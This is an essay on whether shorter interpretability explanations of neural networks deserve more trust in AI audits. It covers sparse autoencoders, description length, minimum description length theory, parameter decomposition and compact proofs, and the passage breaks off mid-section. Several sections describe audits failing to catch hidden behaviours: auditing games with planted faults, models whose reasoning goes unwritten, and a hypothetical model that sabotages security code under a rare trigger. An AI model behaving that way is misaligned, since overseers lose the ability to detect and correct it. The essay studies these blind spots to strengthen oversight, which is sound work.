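# Whether a more compressed explanation of a neural network is a more trustworthy one for oversight

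## Four ways to judge an explanation of a network

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers produce many kinds of explanation, such as a list of the concepts active in a language model at a given word, a map of the parts that carry out some calculation (a *circuit*), a mathematical proof about the model's behavior, or a paragraph of ordinary English. People want these explanations partly for oversight. A network learns its behavior from data, so developers and regulators have no written set of rules to inspect, and someone who reads only the model's answers can miss a fault that has not yet appeared in them.

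A network can be explained in many ways, and researchers need a way to choose among them. Occam's razor favors the simplest explanation. Interpretability researchers formalize this rule by treating an explanation as a compressed message from which a receiver can recover most of the network's internal state. They also judge explanations by how closely one can reconstruct the internal state from them, how easily people understand them, and whether they help an auditor catch misbehavior. If the same explanations scored best on all four criteria, a developer could optimize whichever criterion is easiest to compute, usually compression or reconstruction, and rely on the result in an audit.

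### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. An activation has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and thousands in larger models. Later layers work from these numbers, so any information the model has extracted from the text so far must be in them.

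A person who prints the list learns nothing from it. Entry 412 might be −1.3, but training set that value, and no engineer assigned a meaning to position 412. To work out what the positions mean, early researchers studied individual *neurons*, the units in the middle of a layer that each output a single number. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Researchers call such a pattern, or direction, a *feature*. Much of the field stopped interpreting neurons one at a time and began training second models to find the features.

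That diagnosis is now disputed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) re-examines the cat-and-car network and attributes what had looked like arbitrary packing to the network's architecture and to weak tools. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argue that neurons in language models are also more readable than the field had assumed. If they are right, some of the raw numbers have short descriptions. Someone still has to find and check those descriptions, so judging an explanation is the same problem whether its parts are neurons or learned features.

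### What an auditor wants

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI audit as a structured evaluation that aims to identify risks and improve transparency. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower term "alignment auditing" for investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing, fixed tests and monitoring among the company's methods.

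Auditors can use *black-box tools*, which rely only on a model's inputs and outputs, or *white-box tools*, which also read or change its internals. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a black-box result depends on which prompts they thought of. A developer who knows the test can also fix the model's answers without fixing the reasoning behind them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how far people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic expects the black-box part of that evidence to get worse because, as models improve, more of their thinking happens without appearing in their written reasoning. White-box tools can reach that thinking, but they produce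 activations, which then need to be explained.

One way an auditor can use an explanation is as a source of leads. Suppose an explanation of an activation says that the model suspects a test. The auditor can rewrite the prompt to look less like a test and see whether the behavior changes, or search the training data. If the statement was false, the auditor has lost only a little time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) recommends using its tool, which turns activations into prose, to generate hypotheses in this way.

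The other use of an explanation is as evidence that nothing is wrong. A developer may want to make a *safety case*, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines as an assessable argument showing how risks have been reduced to an appropriate level. Suppose auditors read explanations of ten thousand activations and find no trace of deception. This finding belongs in the safety case only if the explanations would have mentioned deception had it been there. The paper notes that model evaluation in general relies on a similar assumption, that existing auditing techniques can detect misalignment. An auditor looking for leads can tolerate many false statements and some omissions, but for a safety case the omissions matter most, and they are much harder to notice than false statements.

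### Inside a sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a popular tool for finding features, and most of the measures in this field grew up around it. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard design, which in slightly simplified notation is:

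h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vh + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of h)

Here x is the activation, h is the sparse code and x̂ is the reconstruction. The encoder uses W and b, and the decoder uses V and c. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose a model is reading a complaint about a hotel in Lyon and has reached the word "refund". To keep the arithmetic short, let the activation have four entries, x = (−1, 3, 4.5, 4).

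The encoder holds a row of weights and a bias for every feature in the dictionary. A feature that fires when someone returns money might have weights (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) and a bias of −0.4, so the encoder computes 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5 − 0.4 = 5. For a feature that fires on computer code, the same calculation might give −3.25, which ReLU turns into 0. If only three features in the whole dictionary end up above zero, the sparse code consists of those three strengths, with zeros everywhere else.

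The decoder holds a direction for every feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results (c is zero here):

| Feature | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Money returned | 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 3, 4, 0) |
| Customer complaint | 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) | (−3, 0, 0, 4) |
| Reconstruction | | | (−1, 3, 4, 4) |

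The third entry should have been 4.5, so the squared error is 0.25. A person or another language model has to supply the names in the left-hand column by reading passages on which each feature fires, because the SAE doesn't include them.

Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small over a great many activations, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes the use of features. With λ at 0.01, the loss on this token is 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.37. Removing the France feature while leaving the other two strengths unchanged would raise the squared error to 4.25 and reduce the penalty by only 0.02, so the SAE does better to keep it. With λ at 3, the loss is 36.25 with France and 34.25 without it, so the SAE does better to leave France out, even though the hotel is in Lyon and the feature is still relevant.

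Researchers want to limit the number of active features, but that number changes in jumps and training proceeds by small adjustments, so they penalize the sum of the strengths instead. Some designs skip the penalty and keep only the k strongest features. Either way, researchers report the average number of features active on a token, called *L0*, which is 3 in the example. A lower L0 means a sparser code. For real SAEs, whose dictionaries often have tens of thousands of features, Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing tools at L0 values between 20 and 200.

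### Length

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives an exact definition of an explanation's length. Its *description length* is the number of bits needed to send an activation to someone who must recover it to within an agreed tolerance, including whatever the recipient needs to decode the message. With an SAE, the sender transmits both the sparse code and the decoder. The code takes more bits when more features are active, when their strengths are recorded more precisely, and when the dictionary is larger, because identifying one entry among a million takes more bits than identifying one among a hundred. L0 counts only the active features, so an explanation with a low L0 can still have a long description.

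The description length of an explanation in English depends on what the reader already knows. "Refund complaint, France" is a very short message to someone who already knows what refunds and France are. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore defines description length relative to a background theory. It also distinguishes this from two other meanings of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation posits, and the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. For example, a count of entities gives the same score to any two explanations that posit three features, however convoluted the features are.

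A short message may be unreadable. A compressed computer file is an extreme case, since every bit is needed but no part means anything by itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition, *independent additivity*, which requires that a reader can understand each feature separately and combine them to understand the whole. If the features depend on one another, the reader has to consider combinations, and even the pairs soon become too many to remember. Length also has to come with a limit on error, because a message that always reports the average activation is about as short as a message can be, but worthless.

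### Reconstruction fidelity

The limit on error usually takes the form of a fidelity score. For activations the common one is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation over a body of text. Guessing the mean every time gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the mean in the hotel example were (0, 2, 2.5, 2), the activation would lie at a squared distance of 10 from it. An SAE that did as well on every token as on this one would have an FVE of 1 − 0.25/10 = 0.975. Without the France feature the figure would be 0.575.

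FVE weighs an error by its size alone. A small shift in an activation can matter a great deal to what the model writes next, and a large one may not matter at all. *Loss recovered* is a measure of the effect on output. Researchers run the model as normal and record its cross-entropy loss, a penalty that is high when the model gave low probability to the token that came next. They run it again with the activation set to zero, and once more with the SAE's reconstruction in its place. Then

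loss recovered = (H_sae − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)

Suppose the three losses are 2.0 for the intact model, 10.0 with zeros and 2.4 with the reconstruction. The score is 7.6/8, or 0.95, which looks close to perfect even though the reconstruction raises the model's loss by a fifth. Zeros raise the loss so much that most reconstructions score well by comparison.

Both scores are averages over ordinary text, so an SAE can entirely miss a feature that fires on one token in a million and lose almost nothing on either measure. This is a problem for auditing because a hidden behavior with a rare trigger may depend on just such a feature. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the result. Karvonen and colleagues give the limiting case of an SAE with an infinitely large dictionary and an L0 of 1. It could hold one entry for each activation and reconstruct everything perfectly,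 but the explanation of any activation would then be just its entry number. Prose explanations can have the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective doesn't require the text to be readable or to have any meaningful connection with the activation. Two models could in principle end up using English words as a private code.

### Readability

The direct way to find out whether people understand an explanation is to ask them. Raters can look at passages on which a feature fires and grade how well a proposed description fits. This takes time, and Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the ratings are also not differentiable, so a training algorithm cannot compute which small change to an SAE's weights would raise them. Researchers instead train for sparsity and hope that this makes the features readable.

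Researchers use a language model as a judge to rate thousands of features. The judge first reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a description of the feature. It then gets new passages, some that activate the feature at various strengths and some chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which ones make the feature fire. The *auto-interpretation score* is the share of correct predictions. If the judge sorts 17 of 20 passages correctly, the feature scores 0.85.

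A vague description can score high because random passages are easy to tell apart from those that activate the feature. "Text about money" separates refunds from recipes nearly as well as "a customer asking for money back" does. The score also measures when a feature fires, but an auditor may care more about what the model does as a result, which is why Shone and Dunlap study neurons by what they contribute to the model's output. And because the procedure scores each feature separately, an SAE's features could all have excellent scores but together miss a large part of the activation. In the hotel example, no description covers the half-unit missing from the third entry.

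### Uplift

*Uplift* is the increase in an investigator's success rate from having a tool. To measure it, researchers need models whose faults they already know. They usually get these from an *auditing game*, in which one party trains a behavior into a model and an investigator tries to find it. In Sheshadri and colleagues' version, the investigator is a language-model agent that can always chat with the target model, and the researchers add one tool at a time and compare the results. If the agent named the planted behavior in 6 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 9 of 16 with an SAE as well, the uplift would be about 19 percentage points. Interest in such tests has grown as laboratories have changed their goals for interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering toward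 solving safety problems directly.

Uplift is the closest of the four criteria to what an auditor wants, but it depends on the investigator as well as the tool. A weak agent may ignore good evidence, and a very strong one may need no help. Uplift also depends on how guesses are scored and on the planted behaviors, which may not resemble those that arise by accident. In *AuditBench*, the agent submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, so it can raise nine false alarms without penalty. That scoring suits a search for leads but gives little support to a safety case, where the auditor has to know how a tool performs on a model with nothing to find and how often a finding of no problems would be wrong.

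### Plausible, faithful, useful

An explanation can be readable and still be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, with *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects what the model computes. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and takes it for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge, because an implausible one would at least raise doubt.

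Human ratings measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use them at all, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Auto-interpretation scores are a partial exception because they compare a judge's predictions with the feature's actual firings, but they test only a narrow claim about firing. To test a causal claim, researchers intervene by deleting the part that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Even this evidence is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, points out that nobody observes a model's decision-making directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models.

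Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that we should ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. An explanation only approximates the model, so it loses some information, and a determined critic will always find an input on which the two disagree. Shortening an explanation loses more information about the network unless it only removes redundancy.

Neither faithfulness nor plausibility makes an explanation useful. A full record of every multiplication in the network is perfectly faithful, but no auditor could get through it. An auditor looking for sabotage would also get no help from a true report that the model had noticed the hotel was in France, or from a plausible explanation that repeats what the transcript already says. A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input as the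 supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random nouns and verbs when the answer is right, and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users come to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The accidental link between sensible-looking highlights and right answers might not hold for the next model, and users would have no way of knowing.

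### When other things are equal

Ayonrinde and colleagues' version of Occam's razor is "all else equal, prefer the more concise explanation." Ayonrinde and Jaburi attach the same "all else equal" condition to simplicity, which they count among the *explanatory virtues*, the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Suppose two explanations of the same activations are equally faithful, readable and helpful to an investigator, and differ only in length. The shorter one deserves more trust from an auditor only if its statements are more likely to be true of the network, or if a behavior missing from it is more likely to be missing from the network too.

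It is not obvious that two explanations can differ in length but have equal fidelity. A sparse autoencoder's code comes with a learned dictionary, while a paragraph relies on the reader's knowledge of English, so their lengths can't be compared until someone decides what the reader already knows. Fidelity is also hard to match, because two explanations that each have a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.9 can miss different parts of the variance. One might blur every feature slightly, while the other reproduces the common features exactly and drops all the rare ones. A method that minimizes length under a cap on average error tends to drop rare features, because they add the least to the average. An auditor looking for a behavior that appears on one prompt in ten thousand could therefore have good reason to choose the longer explanation, even at the same FVE.

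## Theory: choosing the shortest description

The case for preferring shorter explanations comes from statistics. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed that, when several models fit the same data, we should choose the one that allows the shortest description of the data. This rule, now known as the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, starts from the idea that any regularity in data lets us write the data down in fewer symbols (Grünwald, *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*).

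A one-line program can print a string of 10,000 ones and zeros if the string is 0001 repeated 2,500 times. If the string records the tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole string. If the order is random but zeros are four times as common as ones, a good code needs about 7,200 bits. Finding a shorter description means learning something about the string, such as a repeated pattern or how often each digit occurs.

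The simplest version of MDL uses a message in two parts. The sender describes a hypothesis H, and then describes the data D with the help of that hypothesis. MDL recommends the hypothesis that minimizes

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L is a length in bits. Suppose D is a set of 20 noisy measurements on a graph. A straight line needs only two coefficients, but it misses most of the points, and the sender has to spell out every miss. A polynomial of degree 19 passes through all the points and leaves nothing to correct. It needs 20 coefficients, though, and it tends to predict new measurements badly because it has fitted the noise. A cubic with small errors may well have a lower total than either.

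### Why a shorter hypothesis might be a better one

One argument for preferring short hypotheses is based on interpreting lengths as probabilities. An efficient code gives a message of probability P a length of −log₂ P bits, so choosing a code for hypotheses means assigning each one a probability before seeing any data. A hypothesis ten bits shorter than its rival starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. This explains what a preference for short hypotheses means but doesn't justify it, because somebody had to choose the code. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that simplicity is relative to a code just as probability is relative to a distribution.

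Learning theory offers a reason to prefer simplicity that doesn't depend on a prior. Suppose a program searches a set of classifiers for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample. If the set is so rich that some member would fit any labeling of the sample, a perfect score is no evidence that the chosen classifier will do well on new cases. If the set is limited enough, then with high probability every classifier in it has about the same error rate on new cases as on a large sample. Sterkenburg, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee and uses it to defend Occam's razor without assuming that the truth is simple. Simplicity here is a property of the set of classifiers and has little to do with short formulas. For example, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, yet there are samples of every size for which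 any labeling can be produced by some value of α.

Philosophers still argue about how much this proves. Daniel Herrmann argues that the same theory would equally support "anti-Occam" algorithms, which favor the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that Herrmann omits elements of Occam algorithms that rule out anti-Occam ones. Even they defend Occam algorithms as a pragmatic base for practical methods, not as proof that simple hypotheses are true.

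Grünwald also treats MDL as a strategy for learning from small samples, and considers it a mistake to read it as a belief that simple models are more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, count simplicity among the properties that reliably indicate truth. If Grünwald is right, an auditor has some reason to trust a short explanation of a network, but only to predict activations like those it was fitted to. The learning-theory guarantee has the same limit, since it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Auditors worry about models that behave well on ordinary inputs and badly on unusual ones, where that assumption fails.

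The small-sample argument also applies more to a network's rare features than to its common ones. Researchers can collect large numbers of activations by running more text through the network, so there is little danger of fitting noise for common features. But a feature that is active on one token in 100,000 appears only about ten times in a sample of a million tokens.

### Length depends on the language

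In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The green hypothesis is shorter in English, but a language could have a basic word for grue and need a long definition for green. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) makes the same point about computer programs. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever, but someone could design a programming language in which it is longer.

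The usual reply relies on the *invariance theorem*. A program in one general-purpose language can include a translator for another, so the lengths of the shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most a constant, however long the data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that the choice of language matters only for short sequences, and that we can make any sequence long by putting our existing scientific knowledge in front of it.

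Sterkenburg answers that the order of the choices matters. If we fix two languages and then let the data grow, the difference in measured complexity per symbol vanishes, but if we fix the data first, we can pick two languages that make the difference as large as we like. Neth adds that the convergence results hold for an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and that the versions a computer can run don't always converge.

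Grünwald removes the free choice of code by using a refined form of MDL, which prescribes a particular code for many families of statistical models. This prevents anyone from making a favorite hypothesis look short by changing how it is encoded. The prescription works most cleanly for a finite number of well-behaved families with adjustable parameters. Interpretability has no comparable rule for weighing a list of features against a paragraph of English, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the right measure of simplicity as an open question.

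### Sending GPT-2's activations

Ayonrinde and colleagues treat an SAE as a two-part message of this kind, with the decoder as the hypothesis. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so over enough text the codes make up nearly all of the message. For the length of one token's code they give an approximate upper bound:

DL ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Each active feature takes B bits to encode its strength and log₂ D bits to identify which of the D dictionary entries it is. Using fewer active features (a lower L0) shortens the code, but keeping the error the same then usually requires a larger dictionary, which makes every entry number longer.

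Their worked example compares three ways of sending an activation from the smallest GPT-2, using 7 bits for each number. The first is a publicly available SAE, the second is the raw list of 768 entries, and the third is a *one-hot* code, the extreme case where the dictionary has an entry for every possible activation and the L0 is 1. They count one possible activation for each 128-token text from a vocabulary of 50,257.

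| Code | L0 | Dictionary size | Published length (bits) | Length by the formula (bits) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 | 93% |
| Raw activation | – | – | 5,376 | 5,376 | 100% |
| One-hot | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 | 2,006 | 100% |

The published one-hot figure of 13,993 is wrong. It is the product of 7 and the logarithm of the dictionary size (about 1,999), but the formula adds these two numbers, which gives 2,006. Correcting the error moves the one-hot code from last place to second and reduces the SAE's advantage over it from tenfold to about 1.4-fold.

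The SAE still comes first, but it is the only code of the three that loses information, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. Its lead over the one-hot code is 601 bits. To repair its errors and stay ahead, the sender would have to correct all 768 entries at less than 0.8 bits each. The comparison with raw activations is also less impressive once both codes may make the same errors. By a standard result in information theory, a sender who may lose 7% of the variance in 768 numbers never needs more than 768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,470 bits per activation, provided that the sender encodes many activations together. Most of the drop from 5,376 bits to 1,405 could therefore come from tolerating error and not from the learned dictionary. (The SAE's 1,405 bits is itself an upper limit, so a cleverer code might restore some of its lead.)

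The one-hot code fails because of its decoder, which the formula leaves out. For a collection of a billion tokens, a dictionary with one entry per token needs only 30 bits for each entry number, far fewer than the SAE's 1,405. But the sender must also transmit the dictionary, at 5,376 bits per entry, which makes the whole message longer than the raw activations. The SAE's decoder holds 25,000 × 768 numbers. At 8 bits each, that is about 154 million bits, or 0.15 bits per token over the same collection. Minimizing description length therefore rules out memorization if we count the decoder as well as the codes, while minimizing L0 alone would rank the memorized dictionary first.

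The decoder makes up a smaller share of the total description length as the text gets longer. For a transcript of 10,000 tokens, the SAE's codes take about 14 million bits and its decoder takes eleven times as many.

The receiver's prior knowledge can completely change the ranking. An auditor with white-box access already has the network, so they can recover every activation exactly by running the text through it. Sending the text takes at most 15.6 bits per token. This message explains nothing, even though it has no errors and is about ninety times shorter than the SAE's.

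### Parts that a reader can take separately

Independent additivity, the requirement that readers can understand features separately, excludes messages of this kind. In symbols, with e(z) as the explanation of a feature z, the requirement is

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

For English descriptions, adding can mean just listing, since someone who understands "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" understands "big blue bouncy ball". An ordinary SAE decoder meets the condition because each feature adds its own direction to the result, whatever the other features are doing. A network that turns text into activations does not meet it, because the contribution of one word depends on all the words before it. The condition rules out codes that save bits by letting features modify one another, so the shortest readable explanation will usually be longer than the shortest explanation overall.

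The condition allows features to form a tree. Suppose 20% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds. Training for sparsity favors two features that never fire together, "bird" and "animal other than a bird", with an average L0 of 0.20. A tree instead has a feature for "animal" and, below it, a feature for "bird" that the sender mentions only when "animal" is active. Its average L0 is 0.30, because bird tokens activate both features, but its description length falls from 0.938 to 0.922 bits per token. The saving is small, but "animal" now fires on every token about an animal, which may matter more to an auditor.

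Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the approach on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of many widths and sparsities to about the same reconstruction error, and rounded the feature strengths as coarsely as they could without exceeding that error. They then calculated each SAE's description length from how often each feature took each value.

Narrow dictionaries with many active features needed many bits because the sender had to transmit many strengths. Their features looked like small fragments of digits or, at the extreme, like smears across the whole image. Very wide dictionaries with few active features also gave long descriptions, because the number identifying each active feature took more bits. Their features looked like complete digits copied from the training set. Dictionaries between these two kinds gave the shortest descriptions, and their features resembled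 pen strokes that several digits could share.

In this experiment, the shortest description is also the one a person would find most natural. But the judgment that strokes are more interpretable comes from looking at samples of features, not from a test with readers. Digits are also an easy case because people draw them with strokes, whereas nobody knows in advance what the features of a language model's activations should look like.

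### When a combination gets its own feature

SAEs with larger dictionaries tend to divide features into finer ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Some splits mark real distinctions, but researchers have also found dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts, which take up dictionary entries without explaining much.

Ayonrinde and colleagues analyze the simplest case, with two features, A and B, that are each either on or off. When both are on, the activation is the sum of their directions. A dictionary with only A and B can reconstruct every activation, and so can one with three entries that never fire together (A alone, B alone, and both). The table gives the results when A and B are each on for 10% of tokens.

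| Tokens with both A and B | Dictionary | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% (independent) | A alone, B alone, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% | A alone, B alone, both | 0.12 | 0.685 |

The dictionary with three entries always has the lower L0, so training for sparsity encourages splitting whether or not A and B are related. The third entry shortens the description only when A and B appear together often enough, which at these frequencies means on more than about 2.5% of tokens, or 2.5 times the rate expected by chance. Choosing the shorter description seems sensible if the aim is a tidy dictionary.

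Minimizing description length is less sensible for an auditor looking for a hidden trigger. Suppose a model has learned to sabotage its work when it is running in a company's live systems and the task involves security code. If those two conditions coincide only by chance, the shortest description has a feature for each condition but none for the combination. Both features are still active when the conditions coincide, so the information is available, but the auditor has to think of checking that pair, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs.

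The preference for two entries also depends on how the sender encodes them. The independent case takes an extra 0.016 bits because the sender encodes each feature separately, even though the three entries can never occur together. Encoding the whole combination at once takes the same number of bits with either dictionary, 0.938 in the independent case and 0.680 in the 8% case. Encoding features separately is reasonable because readers are supposed to understand them separately, but the shorter length then reflects the choice of encoding and is no evidence that the network treats the combination as a single thing.

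### What a rare feature costs

The example assumes that the network represents "A and B" by simply adding the two directions. A network that behaves differently when both are present might instead add a new direction, and a dictionary without that direction would reconstruct those activations badly.

To see how little this would lower an average score, take as an illustration a feature that is active on one token in 100,000, and suppose that its squared size when active equals the average variance of the activations. Omitting it lowers the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by

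(1/100,000) × (squared size when active / average variance) = 0.00001

An SAE's FVE would fall from 0.93 to 0.92999. This assumes that the one feature is as large as everything that normally varies in an activation. A feature of ordinary size would change the score even less.

Keeping the feature also adds little to the description's length. Signaling when it is on, and how strongly, takes about 0.00025 bits per token, so a description can include it and still be short. If training drops the feature, the main reason will be that a dictionary has a limited number of places. Training will tend to favor another feature of the same size that is active on one token in 1,000, because including that one reduces the average error a hundred times as much. The calculation shows that the scores would hardly change if SAEs missed dangerous features, but not that SAEs do miss them.

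### Simplicity among other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond to such problems by using more than one measure to judge explanations. They cite two research teams that explained how a network carries out the same algorithmic task. Both explanations seemed valid, but they proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science for a list of virtues that make one explanation preferable to another. The list includes simplicity, accuracy on the data at hand, internal consistency, the ability to connect separate observations, and an appeal to general laws. They also require an explanation to be falsifiable to count as valid.

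For choosing between valid explanations they give most weight to simplicity and two other virtues. One is *fruitfulness*, the probability that an explanation assigns to data nobody had seen when they produced it. Such data can include observations that researchers seek out in order to refute the explanation, and they can come from a different distribution. The other is being *hard to vary*, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

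log P(data | E) − k(E)

where E is the explanation and k measures its complexity. If k is description length, this is the two-part message length with its sign reversed. MDL looks for the explanation with the shortest total message, while being hard to vary requires only that an explanation be better than its near neighbors.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit MDL with improving on sparsity. They write that using description length instead of a count of active features helped to avoid unwanted splitting, gave a principled way to choose a dictionary's width, and made the resulting explanation unique. A remaining weakness is that some active SAE features hardly affect the network's output, so a researcher could change them without contradicting anything the network does. This makes the explanation easy to vary, even if its encoding is compact.

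Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't say how many bits of simplicity are worth a given loss of accuracy. They accept that explanatory virtues can conflict, and suggest looking for explanations that no rival beats on every count. An auditor therefore has no single score for ranking explanations, but can still compare them by testing. A compact explanation that has survived deliberate attempts to refute it on unusual inputs deserves more trust than a compact one that hasn't been tested this way. When those unusual inputs are the ones that matter, a longer explanation that correctly predicts the network's behavior on them is better than a shorter one that doesn't.

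### Describing the weights instead

An SAE describes a network's activations, which are the results of its calculations. The calculations depend on the *weights*, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) try to minimize the description length of the weights a network uses on each input. They treat all the weights as one long vector and look for component vectors that add up to it. Each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be simple, meaning it involves few layers and few directions within them.

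Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that a single component can hold this fact. Changing that component changes the answer on inputs that require the fact, and deleting it should make no difference on other inputs. Their method estimated each component's influence, kept the few most influential, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks.

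The earlier method also needed as much memory for every component as for the whole network, and it worked only within a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead splits each weight matrix into small pieces, each the product of two vectors. A second network estimates how important each piece is on a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalizes any change in the output. A piece with importance 1 therefore stays intact, while one with importance 0 may be partly or fully removed, and the output should stay the same when it is.

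*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It replaced some of the random removals with removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. The method found about 10,000 working pieces, and an average of 205 were necessary at each token.

They justify such a severe test with a false decomposition that would otherwise get a perfect score. It has one component for each training input, which produces the right output on that input and is irrelevant to all the others, plus a leftover component that makes the total equal the real weights. Each input needs only one component and the reconstruction is exact, but the decomposition is a lookup table that someone could build without examining the network at all. It fails once the irrelevant components have to be removable in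 any combination, because leaving some of them in place would spoil the output. A short description and a perfect reconstruction on the training data are therefore not enough to show that the parts are real.

The real decomposition passes this test only partly. The original model's loss in predicting the next token is 2.71. Keeping only the pieces with importance above zero raises the loss to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. An adversary allowed to tamper only with supposedly unimportant pieces changes the output moderately after refining its removals over 20 steps. After 320 steps, the output bears no useful relation to the original.

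Counting bits leads to a different rule for splitting pieces, since the pieces used most often need the most precise description because an error in them affects more outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore penalize a piece that is necessary half the time more heavily than two pieces that are each necessary a quarter of the time. This penalty favors separating two unrelated jobs that share a piece. They call it a proxy because they would like to shorten the description of the computation itself but know of no principled general measure of how simple a computation is.

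Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that a description should have to survive every possible removal. Circuits that are idle on an input can still add faint interference, and an adversary can choose removals that make the interference add up. A description that omits those circuits is much shorter and predicts the network correctly in nearly every case, but it isn't completely faithful. They write that the trade "is usually worth it to us". The failures they have in mind require very particular removals on very particular inputs, unlike failures caused by a rare prompt to an intact model. They are probably right for someone who wants to understand or edit a network's general behavior. An auditor would first want to know whether the omitted circuits could matter in an intact network.

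## Theory: explanations judged by what they prove or predict

Researchers can test whether the omitted parts of a network matter by trying to prove that they don't. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small networks into proofs that the networks are accurate. Leaving out an awkward part of the network shortens the explanation but weakens what can be proved. This is the strongest case for trusting compact explanations, because a short explanation must also support a guarantee about the network's accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the method can evaluate any explanation of a network's mechanism, whichever tool produced it.

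### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention head, a component that sets how much each of the four numbers contributes to the output. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

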